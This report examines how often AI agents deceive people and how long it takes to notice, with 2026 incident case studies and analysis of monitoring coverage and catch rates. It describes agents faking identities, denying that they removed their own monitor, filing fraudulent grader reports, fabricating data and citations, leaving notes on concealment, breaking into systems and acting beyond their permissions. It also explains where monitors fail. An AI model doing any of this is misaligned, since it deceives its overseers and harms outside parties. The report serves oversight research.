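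METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence against common, conspicuous failures but weaker evidence against quiet ones. METR suspected that other misbehaviours, similar to some minor ones Anthropic's assessment had missed, remained undetected.

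If everything goes well, running more copies of the agent helps the utility catch deception sooner, but does not reduce the average number of deceptions it misses first. Suppose each deception has a 10% chance of being caught, and the first catch immediately ends that kind of deception. The utility will then miss nine on average before the first catch. If each copy deceives once a week, that catch will take about ten weeks with one copy and a day or two with 50.

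If fixes are immediate, the number of undetected deceptions of one kind doesn't grow with the number of copies. This is the best argument against the worry that more delegation means more undetected deception.

The argument holds as long as the fix is quick and complete. If the engineers need a week to correct the fault, 50 copies will add about 50 more deceptions during that week, and 500 copies about 500. Each new system may also make a new kind of deception possible, which the utility then has to learn to detect separately.

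Fixes are often incomplete. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff cleaned up a compromised system after discovering that AI agents had escaped from a test environment, but the agents escaped again, undetected, two days later. A less dramatic example is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. This behavior appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues were tracking it by the time GPT-5.4 came out. They forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, up from 11.0 for GPT-5.2.

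Wider use also does little to expose an agent that deceives only when nobody is watching. Each copy's chance of being caught is then close to zero rather than 10%, so the chance of catching any of 50 copies is still low. This is of some concern because models can often tell tests from ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but the possibility makes good test results less reassuring.

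Even when agents misbehave under observation, the 99.5% figure holds only if each copy gives the utility an independent chance to catch it. If one monitor reads all 50 records and accepts the same explanation every time, the chance of catching at least one copy may not be much higher than 10%. Random visits by a crew would come much closer to 50 independent chances.

The argument may also weaken as models improve. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* largely accepts Anthropic's view that Claude Mythos Preview isn't good enough at long-term covert plans to go unnoticed for long. But it says that without better safeguards, Anthropic will probably soon be unable to use this argument to rule out consistent hostile misalignment.

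### Why copies of one model make the total unpredictable

An average of 10 deceptions a year can arise in two very different ways. If the deceptions are unrelated, the utility will usually have between about 4 and 16 a year, and almost never none. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a fault that makes every copy deceive people, about 100 times a year in total, and that there are no deceptions without the fault. The average is still 10, but the utility will have either none or about 100.

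The formula for U gives the same answer for a steady low rate of false inspections as for a small chance of many at once. But an organisation with 100 false inspections at once may lose several stations together, including the ones it was counting on as backups. Most organisations that run a faultless model will have spotless records, which may encourage others to delegate more to models that do have a fault.

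A shared cause also makes multi-step failures more likely. Two steps that each have a 1% chance of failing will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but 1 time in 100 if one hidden fault causes both failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show that a safe average for each step doesn't guarantee a safe sequence.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between the copies' errors was about 0.70, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All ten copies were right together or wrong together far more often than independent forecasters would be.

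Begin and colleagues converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters, N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ), where N is here the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty to hardly any more. The correlation was measured on wrong answers to quiz questions, many of them about common misconceptions, so it could be quite different for deception. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a more serious setting, where four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 all mistook the same real company for the fictional target of an exercise. But a list of incidents leaves out any runs that went well, so it can't show how strong the correlation was.

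Using several different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. In the betting experiment, the correlation between different models was about 0.40, which made ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models make many of the same errors, especially larger models and those from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

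Two monitors that each catch 90% of deceptions would together catch 99% if their misses were unrelated. In the utility example, that would be just enough to keep U at 1.1 if the monitors read everything. If both tend to miss the same deceptions, the second monitor adds much less.

### When can delegation grow while U falls?

U falls whenever p × (1 − c × d) shrinks by a larger factor than N grows. Suppose the utility gives its agent ten times as much work, but a better model deceives people a quarter as often, and the utility raises its catch rate from 90% to 97% with coverage still at 99%. U is then 1.0, slightly less than before the expansion, whereas either improvement alone would have left U higher than before.

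A more honest model lowers U substantially, because it reduces the deceptions that monitors miss as well as the ones they catch. Anthropic built a simulated version of one of its security incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If deception in everyday work fell by the same proportion, the utility could delegate about 2.7 times as much before U returned to its old level. That assumption is very uncertain, since the simulation measured reckless hacking, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside it.

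The utility can also choose when to expand the agent's control. If it connects the agent to a new system only after monitors can read the activity there and engineers know what a false entry would look like, the expansion needn't lower the average coverage or catch rate. If it waits to expand until it has corrected a known fault in every copy, it avoids multiplying that fault. Both precautions slow delegation and take time that the engineers could spend reviewing flags.

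Oversight alone can't keep up with growth indefinitely. If the agent's work doubles every year and p stays the same, the utility has to halve each year the share of deceptions it misses to keep the risk from growing. That share would have to fall from 11% to below 0.4% within five years, so coverage and the catch rate would both have to exceed 99.6%. Long before then, it would probably be easier to find an agent that deceives less often, or to stop giving it more work.

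## Have AI agents deceived people, and how long did it take to notice?

AI agents deceived people, or tried to, several times in 2026. The people responsible for the agents discovered the two best-documented cases within days. The cases that took months to discover were mostly break-ins and other unauthorised actions, and the agents apparently made little effort to hide most of them. Nearly all known cases happened while a developer or government institute was training or testing a model, so they are a poor guide to how often agents do such things in ordinary work.

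### The invented identities

The clearest example comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and with the developers' safety filters switched off. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to make progress by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

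Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The fake identities fit the functional definition of deception well, because they would have led the maintainer to believe that other people supported the code, and approval would have helped the agent with its task. The maintainer refused, so the attempt failed.

The agents' unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems and stopped every run within an hour. Detection therefore took about three days at most. But general security monitoring raised the alert because of the unusual traffic, not the lies. If the agent had told the same lies over an ordinary connection, AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

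AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but this can't fully explain the unauthorised actions, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

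Experts disagree about how significant this behaviour is. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" draws attention away from the people who set up the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming, takes the behaviour extremely seriously. He suspects it is hard to train away, because several developers' models do similar things even though preventing it would be worth billions of dollars to the developers.

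Both could be right. Deceiving people is a normal part of hacking, and AISI had not told the agent to leave real people alone, so the agent may have treated the maintainer as part of the challenge. A water utility's agent, which nobody has asked to hack anything, is probably much less likely to invent a contractor. But if Hobbhahn is right that models take unauthorised routes whenever these look useful, the utility shouldn't rely on that.

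### The agent that denied removing its monitor

The other well-documented case happened at OpenAI during ordinary internal coding work. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while moving a program, then told the programmer it hadn't. Three days earlier, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent had disabled alerts meant for the security team. It had treated an instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app as permission to disable the alerts, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

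ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the missing monitor was discovered on 6 October, and The Korea Times reports that it was removed on the same date, so its absence probably went unnoticed for less than a day. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October. It said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

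The removal has a fairly innocent explanation, because the agent was trying to match another program. The denial is harder to excuse, since it left the programmer with a false belief about whether anyone was watching. Even so, it could have been a mistake, as OpenAI's models sometimes misreport their own work in ordinary chats, where there is no monitor to evade. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, which might help settle whether the denial was a mistake.

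In a third October case, an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). This is worrying for anyone who hopes to catch deception by having AI check AI, because here the deceptive reports came from the checker.

### Invented data and notes about concealment

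OpenAI had started publishing such cases in September, under a voluntary framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six, which include some smaller deceptions. One model couldn't find earnings figures for a county in California, so it invented them. Another had solved a question by itself but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. This has happened more than once, and the earliest example is from October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI published it.

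The made-up citation resembles the utility's false inspection entries. The instructions required evidence that some work had been done, and the agent produced the evidence without doing the work because that was easier. A reader who followed the link would have found a real page, so checking that the citation existed would not have exposed the problem.

OpenAI also found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had left its future self written instructions to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour. One instruction was to be transparent "only if asked". OpenAI says this happened "many" times. These notes are in some ways better evidence of deception than the false denial, because they recur and their purpose is clear. But they come from training, when developers can still correct what they find, and it isn't clear how often a later copy of the model followed the instructions.

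### Break-ins that nobody noticed for months

The four break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's security tests took the longest to notice. All four models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player must break into a fictional company and retrieve secret information.

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its target because the names matched. In each of its four runs, it recognised that the company was real but carried on. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it realised its mistake. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

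Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Anthropic started looking three months or more later, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own, and had identified all three by the next day. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third. A fourth incident, which Anthropic's first scan missed, took about seven months to find.

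In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to deception, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, though it found no attempt to conceal evidence.

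The Mythos 5 case is the hardest to classify. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they labeled 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's steps included a clear statement that the systems were real. In follow-up questioning, its answers acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when it was told the answer was a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise.

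Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading, and a model can talk itself into a convenient belief much as a person can. But under a functional definition of deception, the model doesn't have to know. Its repeated statements that nothing was real helped justify continuing the task and contributed to Anthropic's mistaken first conclusion. The case is best described as recklessness, possibly with some deception, and the possible deception took longest to recognise.

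### OpenAI's message boards

OpenAI's largest incident suggests that people may also see the evidence without recognising what it means. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to 12 May, when an agent that was supposed to be working alone left a message for other agents in a shared internal system. More agents joined in, using the system as an unauthorised message board.

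A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May. But the people who dealt with an outage of the same system in early July did not understand the significance of the messages, and testing resumed. The agents started misusing Hugging Face accounts around 10 July. Hugging Face reported a security breach on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two the next day.

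The activity was first seen after about two weeks but not recognized for what it was until about ten weeks had passed. The team in late May was in a similar position to the clerk who mistook the utility's false inspection entry for a typing error. An earlier alert from a monitor would have helped only if it had reached someone who understood it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming or attempts to mislead users. A month later, OpenAI reported that its agents had in some cases tried to conceal their behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). Outsiders had some opportunity to check OpenAI's account. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and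 collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI's agents had also turned a largely dormant German programming wiki into a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that they used it for roughly two months. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, starting in mid-May. Outside researchers made this public in September, weeks after OpenAI had learned of it. OpenAI had decided not to disclose the incident because it was similar to cases the company had shared before.

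### How long did discovery take?

Two other cases were resolved faster. In March, an engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question from the company's forum. The agent posted a wrong answer there without asking. A second engineer followed it, and for about two hours many employees could see company and user data they had no permission to see. The agent's mistake and unauthorised post were not deception. In one of OpenAI's published cases, monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop it.

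A company can discover an incident long before disclosing it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the company told the Australian government in September. The government couldn't respond until then, even if OpenAI already knew about the breach.

| Case | When it happened | When those responsible for the agent discovered it | Detection lag | Disclosure |
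|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent flagged by monitoring | 2026 | Almost at once | 15 minutes, then 2.5 hours to stop it | Among OpenAI's published cases |
| Meta agent's wrong advice | March | While the data was exposed | About 2 hours at most | 2026 |
| OpenAI agent's false denial | 6 October | 6 October | Probably under a day | 20 October |
| Fake identities in the AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | About 3 days at most | 4 August |
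| Break-in at Hugging Face | From about 10 July | 19–20 July | About 10 days | 21 July |
| OpenAI's internal message board | From 12 May | Seen in late May, understood in July | About 2 weeks to see, 10 to understand | By late August |
| Message board on the German wiki | From mid-May | Some weeks before September | About 3 months at most | September, by outsiders |
| OpenAI agent's payment from someone else's wallet | 26 June | September | 2 to 3 months | October |
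| Breach of the Medicare portal | June | By September | 4 months at most | September, to the government |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | Up to nearly 4 months | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | About 7 months | September |

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives the date of AISI's disclosure. Forlini's October report describes an OpenAI model that found a cryptocurrency wallet the testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete a task. The model considered in its chain of thought whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

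That line was in the logs from 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September. In another June case, a model questioned whether it was ethical to download 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it, then went ahead. Most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

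People noticed quickly when an alarm went off during the work or when the work affected someone who was paying attention, and slowly when the evidence sat in records that nobody had a reason to read. The long lags are therefore not evidence of skilful deception. An agent trying to hide something is unlikely to have been discovered sooner, so these lags are better seen as a rough minimum for how long deception would go unnoticed in similarly unread records.

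Companies can shorten delays in noticing deception without making their models more honest. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, where many of the known cases occurred. If that works, the June cases may turn out to be the worst of a period when agents could already cause trouble but companies hadn't yet started reading the agents' records.

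### When the person in charge would rather not know

In all of these cases, the people responsible for the agent presumably wanted to know what it had done, but that isn't always true. Suppose the utility's managers tell the agent to keep the share of completed inspections above 95% and never ask how it does so. If the agent falsifies entries, the managers get their bonus without having lied to anyone, and they have little reason to check.

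Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied this temptation in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. They ran 13 experiments, many of which used a game that paid participants more money for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they set only a general goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

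The likely explanation is that a person who writes the rule "if it's a three, report a six" can't avoid noticing that this is cheating, while choosing the goal "profit" feels much less like lying. Most delegation to AI agents works the second way, because agents appeal to people by letting them state a goal without specifying the steps.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for language models. When told to cheat fully, the human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time and the models roughly 60% to 95%. Explicitly prohibiting that kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

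The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, which are now very old, so compliance rates may be quite different today. The finding about people should stay relevant for longer, since it concerns how comfortable they are with a vague instruction. But it comes from an anonymous game with small stakes, and a manager who might go to prison for a false safety record would probably be more careful.

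A developer can unintentionally create the same problem in training. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues OpenAI's scoring programs probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect, making it more likely to recur. In the hospital data case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses incorrect and others correct, so it did not consistently penalise what the model had done.

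### What about the cases nobody has found?

The 2026 record can be read as reassuring because the agents left ample evidence. Anthropic could reconstruct its incidents step by step, OpenAI's models wrote down their doubts, and the agent in the AISI test drew attention to itself by pestering a stranger. METR judges current agents to be poor at concealment. If most deceptive agents are this poor at it, people who search the records will find most of the deception.

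Agents that conceal their deception badly are much more likely to appear among the known cases than agents that conceal it well. The known cases therefore show that some agents conceal things badly, but not that all of them do.

A broad search gives better evidence than a collection of incidents because it also covers records that looked normal. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found no further break-ins as severe. If the scan could recognise every such break-in, the 3/n rule would put the rate of any others below about 1 in 160 million, so those records would be unlikely to contain many more.

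The search is much weaker evidence about deception than about break-ins. Anthropic was looking for break-ins, so it sensibly began by checking for signs of internet access. That stage could have excluded an agent that falsely reported finishing its work but never accessed the internet, so the result doesn't rule out such deception.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. AISI reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts after its own incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The researchers who found the German wiki started looking for AI agents on the internet after the attack on Hugging Face, as they explain in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The burst of cases in the second half of 2026 was therefore partly due to more searching, and most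 of the events had happened earlier.

Outside the laboratory, a search of more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, which may be because agents misbehaved more often or because more people used them and posted the results. The transcripts are useful evidence because they come from ordinary use, but people share the ones they find striking and can only share what they have noticed.

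The record also over-represents organisations that publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, most of which METR believes occurred in real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The absence of other developers from these 24 does not mean that their agents behave perfectly. A company that examines its models closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, and there is no industry-wide standard for what to disclose.

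All this makes it impossible to estimate from the known cases how much deception goes undetected. The cases do show that agents sometimes deceive people without being told to, and that serious misconduct can go unnoticed in a well-resourced company's records for months. They provide little evidence that agents are already carrying out long, successful deceptions. If such deceptions were common, some should have come to light by accident, as some human frauds do.

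### How does this compare with human fraud?

*Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analysed 1,921 cases of fraud by employees. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

Even Anthropic's seven months is good by that standard, but the comparison makes the agents' overseers look better than they should. Employees who commit fraud usually work hard to hide it, whereas Anthropic found no concealment in its break-ins. Many of the agents involved were also too new to have deceived anyone for a year. The fraud examiners' figures, like those for AI agents, include only cases that somebody discovered, so the true average for human fraud may be longer too.

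How fraud is discovered is a more useful comparison. Organisations most often catch it because someone nearby notices something odd and tells them. In the fraud examiners' data, 43% of cases came to light through a tip, more than three times as many as through any other method. Most tips came from employees, and many of the rest came from customers and suppliers.

AI agents can leave a detailed record of what they did, which an embezzler would never provide, so an investigation can move quickly once it begins. Anthropic took one day to find three break-ins. But fewer people work alongside an agent, and those who do may see only its finished reports, so people are less likely to become suspicious. At the water utility, the closest thing to a tip came from the crew who found the neglected filters while at the pump house for another reason.

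## How much AI activity is monitored, and how much would a monitor catch?

An AI agent that works mostly with other software has few human colleagues who might notice deception, so the people responsible for it depend heavily on monitors. A monitor can miss a deception by never reading the record of it (a gap in coverage) or by reading the record and not flagging it (a low catch rate). AI companies have published several coverage figures, which are easy to misread, but much less about catch rates.

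### A percentage of what?

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents working for its own staff. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to all of an agent's inputs, actions and chain of thought. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The unmonitored 0.1% came mostly from custom or local set-ups.

Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, later arrived at a much lower number. They worked inside OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July and estimated that, for GPT-5.5 and stronger models, between 75% and 94% of the company's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

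Both figures can be right because they are percentages of different things. OpenAI's figure covers coding, while the lower estimate covers a broader class of agent work that passes through the Responses API, which programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. Cross (2026) reports in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* that the same researchers found 99.2% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible, which is close to OpenAI's own figure for coding.

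Suppose coding made up 60% of the broader class. If 99.2% of the coding and 70% of the rest were eligible for monitoring, the total would be 87.5%, which is within the researchers' range. A company could truthfully advertise the 99.2% while monitors had no access to 30% of its other agent work.

"Eligible" activity also isn't necessarily monitored, since a monitor may not read everything it is allowed to read. The researchers described their estimate as very uncertain in both directions, so the range isn't a firm minimum and maximum.

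Lower coverage leaves more deceptions undetected. If the water utility's agent deceives people 10 times a year and the monitor catches 90% of the deceptions in the activity it covers, about 1.0 deceptions a year go undetected at 99.9% coverage, 1.5 at 94%, and more than 3 at 75%.

The estimate is also out of date. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), it describes the system as it existed on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, and the researchers did not establish what the expanded system covers. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. The exercise also found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

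### Coverage at Anthropic

At Anthropic, monitoring coverage has varied widely between kinds of work. The break-ins during its security tests all happened in an area where monitors read only about 0.2% of the activity. If the monitors picked transcripts at random and the break-ins filled ten of them, the chance that a monitor read even one was about 2%. The monitors probably never saw those transcripts, so the long delay before Anthropic found the break-ins is poor evidence about how good its monitors are.

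Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company responded by pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, to monitor them. It says the company also extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by its most advanced agents. "Most" could mean 60% or 99%. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which suggests that gaps in coverage can open even when no human or AI is trying to create them.

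| Company | Activity counted | Coverage | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal coding traffic | 99.9% monitored | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Internal Codex traffic | 99.2% eligible | Up to 21 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Internal agent traffic through the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | About 75% to 94% eligible | Up to 21 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | The part of its operations where the break-ins happened | About 0.2% sampled | Before the changes |
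| Anthropic | Most other internal work by its most advanced agents | No percentage published | After the changes |

These percentages don't show whether a monitor reads an action in time to stop it. Anthropic's August risk report treats asynchronous monitoring, which examines records afterwards, separately from interventions that block an action. If the utility's monitor reads each day's pump settings overnight, it covers 100% of them, but a dangerous setting could still run all day.

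### Businesses and downloadable models

Hardly any organizations outside the AI companies publish figures on how much of their AI activity is monitored. The surveys come largely from firms that sell monitoring software, which have an interest in reporting gaps in monitoring. Respondents may also count an agent as monitored if its activity is logged but nobody reads the log.

The *2025 AI Agent Index* is more independent. Academic researchers used public information to document 30 prominent agents and found that most of the developers disclosed little about safety. For many agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone could monitor the individual steps an agent took. This doesn't show that coverage is low, since a careful customer can add its own monitoring, but a water utility choosing between two agents might not be able to find out which would be easier to monitor.

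Developers can't monitor what people do with a model they download and run on their own computers, and those people can also modify it. If the utility used such a model, it would have to do any monitoring itself. That could work well, since the utility would control all the records, but nobody else would notice if it didn't monitor the model.

These models are not far behind the ones that leading companies watch most closely. In tests of hacking ability, UK AISI found that the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even if a few developers monitor their models well, other organisations therefore have a fairly short time to prepare for agents with similar hacking skills that no developer is watching.

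Nobody can combine these figures into an estimate of the share of AI agent activity that is monitored worldwide, because nobody knows the total. Even the best figures cover only a few companies' internal work, and most of the systems that people might let agents control don't belong to those companies.

### How developers test their monitors

Since a developer doesn't know how many real deceptions there were, it tests its monitors on examples it knows to be deceptive or honest. The utility's engineers could write 100 logs in which the agent records inspections that never happened, mix them with honest logs, and count how many of the 100 the monitor flags.

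OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors on transcripts containing the kind of harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take, to see whether the monitors flag them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls these examples synthetic attacks. The tests are useful for comparing monitors, but they measure only part of a longer process.

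OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response: activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal calculations, then an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A deception can be passed along through several of these layers and still never reach a person who recognises it.

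Suppose the utility's monitor flags 90% of the false logs, a later filter passes 80% of those on to engineers, and the engineers recognise 70% of the ones they receive. The overall catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. If the utility published only the 90% figure, outsiders would think it missed one false log in ten when it was missing half.

GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish how effective either company's offline monitoring was overall. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts passed later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. But employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour, in which case this result would not show whether the monitor catches subtle misbehaviour.

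It recommended that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, separately for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring process sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers then escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real misaligned model might attempt.

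An outsider could use the first three figures to estimate coverage and the catch rate, then put both estimates into the formula for undetected deceptions. The fourth would give the detection lag. Without the fifth, the test results would be misleading, however fully a company reported them.

The UK AI Security Institute found that a single retired monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of sabotage attempts, depending on how researchers had prepared the attempts (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). A company that relied on the easiest version of such a test could underestimate its missed deceptions by a factor of about 100. The hardest version may overestimate them, since real agents might rarely deceive people so carefully. The miss rate in real use lies somewhere between the two, depending on how real agents behave.

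OpenAI now supplements simulated attacks with tests on recorded incidents, audits of current traffic and attempts by testers to defeat the monitor. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only those that somebody noticed. A monitor that catches all of them may still miss behaviour that people don't yet know how to recognise. An audit of current traffic can find something new if the auditors are better than the monitor at recognising deception.

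GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published information about offline monitoring. Google may now be a third, since its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on monitoring and prevention. Publication will help outsiders more if companies use the same metrics, because at present one company's catch rate may count flags while another's counts cases that people confirmed.

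### Why the catch rate may fall

A monitor that works well on today's agents may work less well on later ones. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how effective they are. The institute has studied how the techniques might fail, first by asking experts and then by testing models.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, charities and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Its central point is that current oversight depends on features of AI systems that are not guaranteed to last. Taylor personally described the present situation as "Not great, not terrible".

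One such feature is that models store memories and communicate with other systems in text. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling its future self to conceal mistakes, and OpenAI could read them because they were in ordinary language. If future models store their memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their internal settings while they work, investigators may find nothing comparable to read.

Harmful actions often look harmful. A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can easily recognise the deletion of a company's backups, but it would have trouble recognising a false inspection entry. Taylor and colleagues therefore see monitoring of actions as a useful minimum that isn't sufficient by itself.

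The experts disagreed about how serious several of the problems would become. For example, they disagreed about whether models would soon do much of their reasoning without text. They also disagreed about whether bad behaviour in tests designed to tempt a model is meaningful evidence. Taylor and colleagues still concluded that oversight was likely to get worse unless developers intervened, and that newer methods were not mature enough to compensate.

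Those newer methods include reading a model's internal calculations and training models to admit what they have done. Simple versions of the first method, such as OpenAI's activation probes, are already in use. Training for honesty is less developed, and a model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training. Many of the experts still thought such training could become central to oversight with enough work.

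In May this was mainly a forecast. By December the institute had measurements from testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than expected.

### What do monitors lose if agents write less down?

Most of the concern is about the chain of thought. If the utility's agent writes "no crew available, mark it as inspected anyway" there, a monitor can recognise the deception even though the inspection log looks normal. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only actions, that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

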